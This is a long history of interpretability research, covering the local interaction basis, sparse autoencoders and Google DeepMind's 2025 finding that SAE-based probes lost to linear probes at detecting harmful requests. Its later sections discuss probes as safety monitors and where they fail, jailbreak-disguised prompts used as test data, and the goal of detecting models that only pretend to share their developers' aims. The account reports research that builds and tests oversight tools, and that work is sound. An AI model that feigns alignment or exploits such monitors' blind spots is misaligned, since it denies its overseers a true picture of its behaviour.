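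Greenblatt's own interpretability research also contributed to the change of mind, but most of it was never published. He had studied how models with two to four layers choose between "is" and "was". He picked this behaviour because it has a relatively large effect on a model's loss, whereas in his view many researchers pick behaviours that look easy to explain. He found many small rules and corrections to those rules, and no simple way to summarise them. Apart from the recollections on the podcast, which include no measurements, other researchers have had little to check or learn from.

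### Apollo Research's local interaction basis

Redwood's doubts about causal scrubbing became public after the method did, whereas Apollo Research published a method and its negative results together. In May 2024, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues introduced a new way to break activations into features in *The Local Interaction Basis*, and reported in the abstract that it brought no substantial improvement on language models. Apollo Research called the work "mostly a negative result" in a summary.

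The goal was to choose new axes for a network's activations so that each would matter to the later computation and affect as few axes as possible in the next layer. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards, with two steps at each earlier layer.

The method first uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. It drops directions with almost no variation and rescales the rest so that they all vary equally. It then collects gradients over many inputs, which measure how much a small change in each direction would change each feature in the next layer. It rotates the axes to line up with the main directions among these gradients, drops any direction that has almost no effect, and scales each remaining direction according to its influence.

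For example, suppose the first step leaves two directions with strengths $a$ and $b$, and the next layer computes $2a + 2b$ and $0.5a - 0.5b$. Each direction affects both results, so there are four connections. The gradients point along $a + b$ and $a - b$. With those as axes, each result depends on only one axis, which leaves two connections. If the next layer computed only $2a + 2b$, the method would drop $a - b$, while PCA would keep it. In a real network the gradients differ from one input to the next, so a single set of axes is a compromise, and Bushnaq and colleagues had no proof that their method always gave the fewest connections.

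They compared their axes with those from PCA alone by deleting connections, weakest first, and counting how many they had to keep to preserve the network's performance.

### Small networks and language models

The first test used five small transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 20 give 7. The results were mixed. Across the middle layers of all five networks, PCA produced around 14 directions that seemed irrelevant to the output, while the new method produced only 3. The new axes needed fewer connections across the attention layer in every network, but across the layer of neurons in only three. Such networks represent numbers as waves of different frequencies, so a clean direction should follow a single frequency. The new axes were clearly better at this in only one network. Bushnaq and colleagues labelled their tidy diagram of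 this task as cherry-picked.

The method did better on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. The networks were only about 47 per cent accurate, but the new axes needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks. One of these axes separated animals from vehicles. In the final layer, it alone had an AUROC of 0.932, against 0.946 for the network's full output, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several directions. When the researchers set the activation along this axis to its average for the correct group, the network's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent, which is good evidence that they had understood the axis's role.

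They then tried the new axes on two language models, the very small TinyStories-1M and OpenAI's GPT2-small, released in 2019. On TinyStories-1M the new axes needed somewhat fewer connections than PCA. On GPT2-small the advantage was slight and noisy according to the paper, but Apollo Research's summary reported no advantage. With either set of axes, the researchers could delete 80 to 95 per cent of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, an allowance they acknowledged was generous.

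The features were no easier to understand than those from PCA. In GPT2-small, the first four directions corresponded to a token's position in the text, but PCA found these too. Most of the others the researchers examined made little sense. One direction responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explained the texts on which it was moderately active. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in a footnote that SAE features seemed easier to interpret.

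### The missing assumption

The most likely explanation for the failure is that the researchers deliberately assumed the model doesn't use superposition. The method can't find more axes than the activation has dimensions, so it can't give every feature its own axis if the model does use superposition. Apollo Research said it left out superposition to start with the simplest version of its theory and to try a different approach from the rest of the field.

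In the discussion under the summary, a reader suggested another possible cause, softmax saturation. When one option already has nearly all the weight, gradients can be close to zero, so the method might miss a real connection. One of the researchers doubted this because measuring gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activation had given similar results. His best guess was superposition, meaning that models use more feature directions than dimensions. The failure fits that explanation but only weakly supports it, because the team hadn't built a version of the method that allowed for superposition and shown that it worked.

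Apollo had less to lose from this report than Redwood had from its own. Nobody outside the project relied on the local interaction basis, and Apollo had no earlier public successes with it to take back. Apollo had also just published a paper on sparse dictionary learning, which does allow for superposition.

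## 2023 to 2024: Sparse autoencoders and the limitations published with them

By the spring of 2024, when Apollo Research published its method, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had made scaling up sparse autoencoders a priority. Both teams published long lists of reservations alongside their results.

### October 2023: a one-layer model

After giving up on designing models with readable neurons, Anthropic's team turned to a one-layer transformer, the simplest language model the team could not explain. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on it and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents, or eight for each neuron.

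Their main example was a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which this latent was active. The share was 25 per cent where the latent was barely active and 98 per cent where it was strongly active. Deleting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The latent didn't correspond to any single neuron. When the researchers looked at the 20 examples that activated each neuron most strongly, they found only one that contained Arabic script. In a second transformer with different random starting weights, they found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the original's.

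The latent also did not fire on several instances of "al-", the Arabic for "the", where a different latent fired. Anyone monitoring the model for Arabic would therefore need more than one latent.

Bricken and colleagues conceded that they had cherry-picked the latents in this part of the paper. They needed concepts that a simple rule could define, such as a script or a DNA sequence, and most concepts can't be defined that way. They also warned that the results might not carry over to larger models. In a one-layer model, each latent affects the output almost linearly, which suits a method for finding linear directions. They still had no satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

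The researchers had deliberately chosen a fairly weak method. More powerful algorithms can find which few directions make up an activation, but they might recover features that the model cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as a layer of neurons, so the model should be able to use whatever the encoder finds.

### April 2024: Google DeepMind tries to improve the method

On 19 April 2024 Nanda posted *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a summary of several short studies. In one of them, Google DeepMind's team kept an SAE's dictionary but replaced its encoder with a stronger algorithm for choosing the latents for each activation. SAEs trained with many active latents had better dictionaries, even when the algorithm could use only a few latents at a time. This suggests that a strong sparsity penalty, which is meant to make latents readable, can also make the dictionary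 worse.

Several of the other studies had negative results. The team found that Anthropic's "ghost grads" did worse than the existing remedy. It also tried a list of Anthropic's other suggested improvements and adopted only one, a change to a setting of the training algorithm. In another study, the team looked for a simple network to test SAEs on. It tried compressing models built with Tracr, a tool that turns a known program into a transformer, but came to think that compression might be very difficult without changing the program. A network from Anthropic's superposition paper was too simple to be an interesting stand-in for a language model.

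These failures concerned training recipes and test cases, so they gave little evidence of whether SAEs were useful. The study closest to a practical use involved steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The team sometimes got better results by building the direction from SAE latents, but at other times struggled to improve them this way.

The same month, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a remedy for shrinkage, the understating of latents' strengths that the sparsity penalty causes. Their encoder decides separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is:

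$$f = \mathbb{1}[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_d) + b_{\text{mag}})$$

The first factor, the gate, is 1 for an active latent and 0 for an inactive one. The second factor is the strength, and the symbol between them means multiplying entry by entry. The sparsity penalty applies only to the gate's side of the calculation. Because the two sides share their directions, each latent in effect keeps its full strength above a threshold and is zero below it.

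Suppose a latent's total is 1 when its feature is present and 0.3 when its feature is absent but others interfere. An ordinary encoder can remove the interference only by subtracting 0.3 from every total, which reduces the real signal to 0.7. A gated encoder with a threshold of 0.5 returns 1 for the real signal and 0 for the interference.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested the gated SAEs on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. They measured fidelity by putting the SAE's reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation and calculating how much of the performance survived:

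$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the model's loss when zeros replace the activation. As with Redwood's score for causal scrubbing, a very bad baseline makes a high score easy to get. If the loss were 3 with the original activation and 12 with zeros, an SAE that raised the loss to 3.45 would still score 95 per cent.

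At many of the places the researchers tested, gated SAEs needed only half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same fidelity. A gated SAE takes up to 50 per cent more computing to train, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50 per cent more latents to make the comparison fair.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues then checked whether the new latents were easier to understand. Twelve raters judged whether each of 342 latents was interpretable, without knowing which kind of SAE it came from, and their answers were scored as 0 for "no", 1 for "maybe" and 2 for "yes". The gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. The researchers concluded only that the two kinds were comparably interpretable, despite the large gain in fidelity.

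In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team acknowledged that it had not tested whether its sparse autoencoders' latents matched causally meaningful steps in the model's computation. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at NeurIPS later that year, added that better reconstructions would not necessarily be more useful for downstream tasks, and that researchers had no agreed way to find out whether they were.

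### May 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May 2024, Anthropic published results for a larger model. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which the company was selling at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for each token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

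Many of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. That left roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Some latents counted as dead may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample. The researchers expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

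Many of the live latents were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, though the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to bugs in code, flattery, scam emails and deception. When the researchers fixed a latent at several times its normal maximum, the model's behaviour usually changed to match the latent's concept. In one test they asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer can't do, and it replied that it had. When they set a latent for internal conflict to twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and said it couldn't forget it.

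These interventions are good evidence that the latents can affect the output, but weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention, because the researchers pushed the latents' activity beyond its normal range. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of a latent for deception, since a model needs to represent lying to discuss it.

The researchers also made a small comparison with probes. For a few concepts, they took the examples they had used to find a latent and subtracted the activations for the negative examples from those for the positive ones. They couldn't interpret any of the resulting directions, and most didn't steer the model as intended, even where the latent did. But a direction computed from a handful of examples is a weak baseline. The researchers restricted their conclusion to cases with very few examples and wrote that "it remains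 to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice".

Their section on limitations was long. It included some practical ones, such as having trained the SAEs on text without any of the conversations that Claude learns from in its final training. The following were more serious:

- **Evaluation.** The team had no principled way to trade accurate reconstruction off against sparsity and, as Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in the 2026 reissue, no rigorous test of faithfulness.
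- **Missing features.** The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. With existing methods, finding them all would take far more computing than training Claude had.
- **Cross-layer superposition.** A model may spread one feature over several layers. If it builds half of a feature before the layer that an SAE reads and half after it, the SAE can only find the first half.
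- **Shrinkage.** The team believed this significantly harmed its SAEs. It had tried a different sparsity penalty, which improved the usual metrics but made the latents harder to interpret.

The failed penalty is the most informative item on this list because it is an actual result. The team generally found that SAEs with a lower loss had more interpretable latents, so they used the loss to decide how to train them. With this penalty, the numbers improved but the latents became less interpretable, and the researchers didn't know why.

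### July 2024: missing features and open problems

Two months later, Chris Olah listed five remaining hurdles in Anthropic's July update, including missing features and cross-layer superposition. A year earlier he would have called superposition itself the most important problem in the field. He now thought researchers had made very significant progress on it and could work on the remaining hurdles in parallel.

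Olah also estimated how many features were missing. One of the team's SAEs had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections, and each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such places. This suggested that Claude had at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah compared the missing features to dark matter and thought it might be effectively impossible to find the rarest ones.

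The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. If a model represents some shops as combinations of more common features, such as "coffee shop" and the name of a street, fewer features are missing than estimated.

In the same update, three members of the team took up the May paper's question of how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. The May paper had mostly measured the reverse, whether the concept was present when the latent fired. Both matter for a safety monitor, because a latent that fires only on dangerous requests is of limited use if it misses most of them.

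The researchers had Claude rate 160,000 short passages for their relevance to each of four concepts. They found too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, but enough about brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. The latents assigned to these three concepts did not fully match them. The team had some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic, as with Arabic script in the one-layer model, but wasn't sure that this explained all the mismatches.

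Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope*, a collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, on 31 July 2024, the same day as Anthropic's update. Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so the company released the collection for outside researchers to use. It contained more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of the latents probably overlapped. Training the collection took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

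Despite this investment, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, called SAEs "still an immature technique". They noted that researchers did not agree on any reliable measure of an SAE's quality. They also worried that larger dictionaries might use their extra latents for combinations of common features instead of new features, like the blended latent for "royal" and "young" in the earlier example.

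Nanda wrote the report's list of open problems, which included whether SAEs find the "true" concepts in a model and whether they could improve performance on real tasks "compared to fair baselines". The first suggested task was detecting or fixing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Google DeepMind's own test in March 2025 was close to this suggestion.

### Which caveats could be wrong

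Some of these caveats were predictions. Bricken and colleagues' doubt about larger models proved largely unfounded in less than eight months, at least for finding interpretable latents. It took about ten weeks to learn whether latents fire reliably, and the answer was less favourable.

Olah's estimate is also specific enough to check in part. Researchers could list the streets a model knows, look for a latent for each, and see whether larger dictionaries fill the gaps at the expected rate. The claim about cross-layer superposition is harder to check, because the team said it believed many features were spread across layers but did not say how many. Almost any number would fit that claim.

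The admission that nobody could properly evaluate SAEs would have been true whether SAEs later beat every other method or lost to all of them. The same goes for calling the technique immature or the research preliminary. Such statements were honest and useful to readers, but they were too general to deserve much credit as warnings of a particular failure.

By contrast, the doubts about practical usefulness were easy to test. Researchers could train a good classifier without an SAE and compare it with one that used an SAE on the same task. Anthropic did this in the autumn.

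### October 2024: the classifier study

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether SAE latents could help recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained one classifier on the strengths of the latents and another, an ordinary linear probe, on raw activations. The first used a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so that it would rely on relatively few latents.

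The researchers used an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet, with a dictionary of 1 million latents for Sonnet. They had trained the SAEs on extra biology text to get more detailed biology latents, which gave the SAEs some help that a general-purpose dictionary would not have had.

A prompt contains many tokens, so the researchers tried two ways of choosing which activations to use: the last token alone, or each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. With the highest strengths, latents did better than raw activations on every synthetic test set. On prompts written by people, the last token worked better, and in Claude 3 Sonnet raw activations were slightly ahead of latents. The researchers suspected that using the highest strengths led to overfitting, because it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

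The best result for SAEs came from a synthetic test set that the researchers had translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and into encodings such as base64. The classifier using latents had an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it misranked 4 per cent of the pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.90. The gap was larger than on the same test set before translation, as one would expect if a latent represents a concept regardless of the language.

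The latents also helped the researchers find a flaw in their data. The classifier was using one latent as a sign that a prompt was harmless, but that latent responded to a style unrelated to harm. In three of the synthetic test sets, including the translated one, this style was much more common in harmless prompts. When the researchers removed the latent and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on those three sets but not on the prompts written by people. Some of the classifier's success on translated text may therefore have come from this accidental pattern. That wouldn't necessarily explain its lead, since a probe can learn the same pattern. In a further test, the researchers used accidental patterns to mislead both classifiers, and found that such patterns were easier to identify from latents than from raw activations.

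The researchers also trained classifiers on the residual, which is the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. These classifiers did about as well as those trained on the latents or the raw activations. If the SAE had captured everything relevant to harmful prompts, the residual should have been nearly useless for classifying them.

They didn't investigate this, but suggested that shrinkage might be the cause. In the example from the first part of this history, the activation was (3, 4) and shrinkage reduced the latent's strength from 5 to 4.95, so the reconstruction was (2.97, 3.96) and the residual was (0.03, 0.04). This residual is tiny but points in exactly the same direction as the latent, and a classifier can make up for its size with larger weights. Repeating the experiment with Google DeepMind's gated SAEs, which had largely eliminated shrinkage, would have been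 a good test of this explanation. If the residual had still done as well, it would have been more likely that the SAE was missing relevant information.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues concluded that latents had advantages in a few situations but made a classifier considerably more complicated. They called raw activations "a strong baseline" and thought raw activations might be preferable when performance mattered more than the benefits of latents. They described the study as preliminary, in the same terms the team used for its monthly updates.

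The study came a year after Anthropic had listed monitoring among the possible uses of a good dictionary, and five months after the comparison with weak probes. Its results for SAEs were mixed, but it showed that much of their apparent advantage over probes in May had depended on the probes having so few training examples.

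## March 2025: Google DeepMind reports that sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes

Anthropic's classifier study had found that sparse autoencoders performed about as well as linear probes. Five months later, on 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a clearer loss for sparse autoencoders in a post called *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*.

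The team had put a lot of effort into SAEs without being able to tell how well they worked. The latents clearly had some structure, but anyone who typed an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, would find active ones that didn't quite match any clear explanation. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, they should already make it possible to do something that was hard without them.

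The team therefore looked for a practical task with a strong baseline. They would have considered SAEs worth refining if the method had beaten the baseline, or come close to it while working differently. If SAEs failed, other researchers could use the task to measure later versions.

### Why a few latents might generalise better

The team wanted a task that it could score objectively, that people outside interpretability cared about, and that gave SAEs a good chance of succeeding. It chose to train classifiers on one kind of data and test them on another. Classifiers often fail on the new data because they rely on accidental patterns in the training data.

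For example, suppose an SAE has one latent for danger and another for questions. In the training data, every harmful request is a dangerous instruction, so the two latents have strengths (1, 0), and every harmless request is a safe question, with strengths (0, 1). A classifier that uses both latents will learn something like danger minus question, which separates the two groups perfectly. If we then test it on a dangerous question, (1, 1), and a safe instruction, (0, 0), it gives both a score of 0. A classifier that uses only the danger latent gives them 1 and 0, correctly ranking the dangerous question as more harmful.

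The team expected something similar with real SAEs. A linear probe on the whole activation can pick up many small accidental patterns, whereas a probe on a few latents would have to rely on the most important concepts. But this only works if the SAE has suitable latents and training selects them. In the example, the question latent separates the training data as well as the danger latent does, but a classifier that used only the question latent would put the two test requests in the wrong order.

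### The data

The task was to detect harmful intent, meaning that a user asks a model to do something harmful or help with it. The label depended only on the request, so a jailbreak request still counted as harmful if the model complied.

This choice of definition affects which probes look good. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear probe trained on plain requests also classified successful jailbreaks as harmful. The researchers counted this as overfitting because they wanted the probe to follow the model's own tendency to refuse, but the classification would have been correct under Google DeepMind's definition.

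For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Their out-of-distribution (OOD) set combined another collection of harmful requests with internal chat data and a set of prompts that sound toxic but aren't, which models often refuse by mistake.

The researchers then made the task harder in two ways. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks. They also left alarming text in other prompts but changed the request to something harmless, such as counting the words in the text. A probe that reacted to alarming words would wrongly flag these prompts as harmful.

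The training data included four of the jailbreaks and two of the innocent changes, and the OOD set used two others of each. Where the jailbreaks varied in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the final test harder. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples (unseen prompts of the same kind as the training data) and 3,850 OOD examples. Because the OOD set had both new sources and new changes to the prompts, a lower score on it wouldn't show which was responsible.

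The model was the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Probes were most reliable at layer 20 of 42. Taking the highest value anywhere in the prompt generally worked best, but using only the value at the marker that ends the user's message worked about as well.

### The results

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 on the OOD set. On the OOD set, it therefore misranked roughly one in a thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers had expected it to do well on familiar data because, unlike an SAE, it learns from labels, but they were surprised that it did so well on new data.

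Single latents were much worse overall and couldn't even fit the training set. The best one came from SAEs the team had trained further on chat data, and it sometimes performed nearly as well as the linear probe.

The team then trained probes on between 2 and 50 latents. In the detailed results, probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe, but the post's summary gives about 20 as the number needed to fit the training data. The SAE probes did nearly perfectly on validation data and distinctly worse on the OOD set, while the linear probe's performance hardly dropped. The team had predicted that the SAE probes would generalize better.

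The researchers also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. This probe could use every latent, so the limit on the number of latents couldn't explain a poor score. The table shows how far this probe fell short of one trained on the original activations.

| SAE that made the reconstruction | Training | In-distribution test | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
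| SAE trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these are differences in AUROC, the score the team used for the linear probe, the probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored about 0.95 on the OOD set. It would have misranked about 5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 0.1 per cent for the probe on the original activations. On familiar data it scored less than 0.003 lower, so a test without OOD examples would barely have shown the gap.

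Smith and colleagues concluded that the SAEs were losing information relevant to harmful intent. Anthropic's researchers had suspected shrinkage when they found useful information in the part of the activation that their SAE failed to reconstruct. Shrinkage is a less likely explanation here, because Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, a design that Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues introduced in *Jumping Ahead* (2024). A JumpReLU latent, like a gated one, keeps its full strength above a threshold. The sparsity penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths, so understating those strengths does not reduce the penalty.

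The linear probe scored 0.999, so SAEs had almost no room to do better, though the team would have been encouraged if they had come close. But the experiment couldn't show whether SAEs have an advantage on tasks that are hard for linear probes. Recognising unanswerable questions is one such task. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) found that the performance of both SAE latents and linear probes on this task varied a lot on new datasets, and that a few latents matched the linear probe on one of them.

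The team also concluded that developers could use linear probes to monitor for unsafe behaviour with little compute. The AUROC of 0.999 makes this look easier than it is, because a working monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, the study's probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

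### Giving SAEs a fair chance

When the first SAE results were disappointing, the team checked whether the comparison was unfair. One possible problem was that the SAEs for the chat version of Gemma hadn't been trained on any of the model's own replies. Lieberum and colleagues had trained them on ordinary documents formatted as user messages. Detecting harmful requests seemed closely tied to chat, so the SAEs might have lacked the right latents.

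The standard measure had shown little sign of this. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues measured fidelity on 1,024 of the chat model's replies. Reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base model (Gemma before chat training) raised the loss almost as little as those from SAEs trained on the chat model. They speculated that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, an SAE could miss those features and still score well on loss.

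Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data and also fine-tuned the existing ones, continuing their training on that data. Both approaches helped about equally, but neither matched the linear probe. Fine-tuning closed about half the gap, and the team used it for the remaining experiments because it was quicker.

The researchers also tried several versions of fine-tuning. They started from both base-model and chat-model SAEs. They tried starting before the original training had finished, to keep the total amount of training the same. They reset some latents at random, in case the existing ones all represented other features and couldn't adapt. They also added the requests used to train the probes to the fine-tuning data. None of this made a clear difference to how well the SAE probes detected harmful intent. The team found this curious and suspected that its measurements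 were too noisy to distinguish the versions.

SAEs fine-tuned with resets were better at detecting harmful requests than the originals, but their latents could score lower for interpretability than those of the original chat-model SAEs. Smith and colleagues suggested that the reset latents had had too little training to become readable. The team had warned in *Jumping Ahead* that it was unclear how well its interpretability scores tracked usefulness.

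The team also compared two ways of choosing latents. In the first, it ranked them by the difference between their average strengths on harmful and harmless prompts. In the second, it trained a classifier with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, adjusted the penalty until about the desired number of latents remained, and then retrained on those latents without the penalty. The two methods gave similar results, so a poor choice of latents is less likely to explain the failure.

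Finally, using each latent's highest strength in the prompt helped less than it had in Anthropic's study, where Bricken and colleagues used prompts about biology. The evidence in those prompts may be scattered through the text. Smith and colleagues thought that in Gemma, information about harmfulness is concentrated at the end of the user's message, so searching the rest of the prompt would add little.

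### An SAE finds a flaw in the data

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, which probably improved the rival probe. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. A probe could have scored well by learning to recognise questions, and then failed on new data.

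The two datasets had other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team made the formatting uniform before running the final comparison.

The linear probe therefore learned from data that SAEs had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues assumed that without the cleaning it would have picked up the same accidental patterns and generalised less well, and they acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs. They didn't report how either kind of probe performed before the cleaning, so we can't tell how much the cleaning affected the comparison.

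It's also unclear whether they needed an SAE to find the flaw. They doubted they would have noticed it with linear probes alone, unless someone had read through the prompts, but thought they could plausibly have found it without SAEs, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

A researcher can use this technique without an SAE for the model of interest. For example, they could use an SAE for a small open model to find a flaw in data meant for a much larger one. This makes SAEs more widely useful, but it also means that the success was in understanding a dataset and was only weak evidence that SAEs can explain what a model is doing.

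### Possible explanations

Smith and colleagues distinguished three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn: accidents of the particular training examples, patterns that hold throughout the training sources but not elsewhere, and real signs of harmful intent. The SAE probes did nearly perfectly on unseen prompts from the training sources, so they hadn't just memorised accidents. They must have relied more than the linear probe did on patterns peculiar to those sources. The researchers considered four possible reasons for this.

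The team had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few concepts the model uses, such as danger, violence and profanity. That might be wrong, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of latents for it. This could be a fundamental problem for SAEs, because people want to monitor concepts like harmful intent. Alternatively, the concept might be fuzzy and depend on the labelers' values, but then it would be surprising that a linear probe trained on one set of labels did so well on others.

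The SAEs might also have learned the right concepts imprecisely, or missed some of them, in which case a probe could use only the nearest available latents. Both explanations fit the improvement from fine-tuning on chat data and the test on reconstructions, where a probe with access to every latent still did worse on new data. If either is correct, better training might solve the problem.

The remaining possibility was that SAEs represent accidental patterns, such as the one captured by the question latent, just as well as real ones. A sparse probe might then select misleading latents, but a researcher could read the labels and remove them. The team had in effect done this by cleaning the data, and the gap remained, though cleaning would have removed only the patterns somebody had noticed.

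Smith and colleagues guessed that several of these causes contributed. They had also become "a lot more confused" about whether even an ideal SAE should generalise better than a linear probe. The experiment tested two assumptions at once, that the SAEs had found the right concepts and that a probe on a few such concepts generalises better, so its failure doesn't show which was wrong. This mattered less for the team's practical question, because a linear probe did the important task of detecting harmful intent well and with little compute, and current SAEs did it worse.

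### Two further problems with the team's SAEs

The post also dealt with a defect in the JumpReLU design. Some latents, already reported in *Jumping Ahead*, fired on more than a tenth of all tokens, and many of them seemed uninterpretable. Latents this frequent made up less than 0.06 per cent of a dictionary of 131,000, or fewer than 80, but they contributed to a large share of the reconstructions.

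The sparsity penalty allows such latents because it depends only on how many latents are active on average. Two latents that each fire on 10 per cent of tokens cost the same as one that fires on 19 per cent and another that fires on 1 per cent. Smith and colleagues tried a penalty that also depends on the square of each latent's frequency. Up to a constant factor, it has this form:

$$\sum_i \left( p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0} \right)$$

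Here $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which a latent fires, and $p_0$ is a constant the researcher chooses. If $p_0$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.40 for the even pair and about 0.56 for the uneven pair, so training now favours the even pair.

The new penalty largely eliminated the frequent latents and made reconstruction only slightly less accurate. But the team hadn't tested it on practical tasks, and the penalty might only have split each unreadable latent into several less frequent, equally unreadable ones. When a reader raised a similar concern, one of the researchers agreed it was plausible and said they would probably have checked further if they had been continuing with SAE work.

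The other problem was that researchers usually score interpretability by averaging over latents, with each one counted equally. Suppose an activation has 1,000 numbers, and an SAE has 1,000 unreadable latents that reconstruct it perfectly. If we add 100,000 latents that each fire only on a particular pair of words, the average score will be excellent, even though the unreadable latents still do all the reconstruction.

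The team also recommended giving more weight to latents that fire more often, which it had not done in its earlier work. In 2024, human raters had found little difference between the team's gated and JumpReLU designs. Using the new weighting and an automatic score instead of human raters, the team found that gated SAEs seemed to do best when few latents were active.

### The decision and its reasons

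Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and much of the basis for moving away from SAE research came from other evidence. They cited outside studies in which SAEs had also done poorly at probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). They thought most of the successes against clear baselines involved contrived tasks or very simple concepts. They argued that if SAEs were really a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat other methods.

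The team also pointed to known defects in sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Latents are often hard to interpret when they fire weakly, and they can fail to fire when their concept is present. In one version of this problem, called absorption, a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for animals might fire on most animals but not on cats, because the SAE has a separate latent for cats. The team doubted that anyone could fix all such problems, or that models have a single true set of concepts for an SAE to find.

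Nanda, the team's leader, explained his reasoning in an exchange on X that Marks copied into the comments under the post. He said he had not changed his mind "solely off of our OOD probing work", and he found it awkward to announce an overall judgement alongside one experiment that was only part of the reason for it. He admitted that the experiment had made a stronger emotional impression on him than his other reasons.

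Members of the team disagreed about how much weight the result deserved. Nanda would have been happy if SAEs had done slightly worse than linear probes, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. Arthur Conmy, another of the researchers, had become more doubtful about interpretability in general and had already moved mostly to other work on model internals and evaluation.

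### What "deprioritising" meant

The team gave lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs, meaning work on understanding and improving the method. This was a large change, because both main goals in Google DeepMind's first progress update had been about SAEs. The team now planned to study how training changes a model, examine models deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

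The researchers planned to keep using SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour. They didn't call SAEs useless or tell others to stop working on them, and they didn't rule out returning to that work themselves if they found an important and manageable problem or if others made significant progress. They admitted that it was extremely hard to tell which flaws were fundamental and which could be fixed.

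They did advise other SAE researchers to spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on understanding what limits SAEs in practical tasks. Their own papers on gated and JumpReLU SAEs had been mainly about that trade-off. They were more encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a variant that seemed to reduce absorption.

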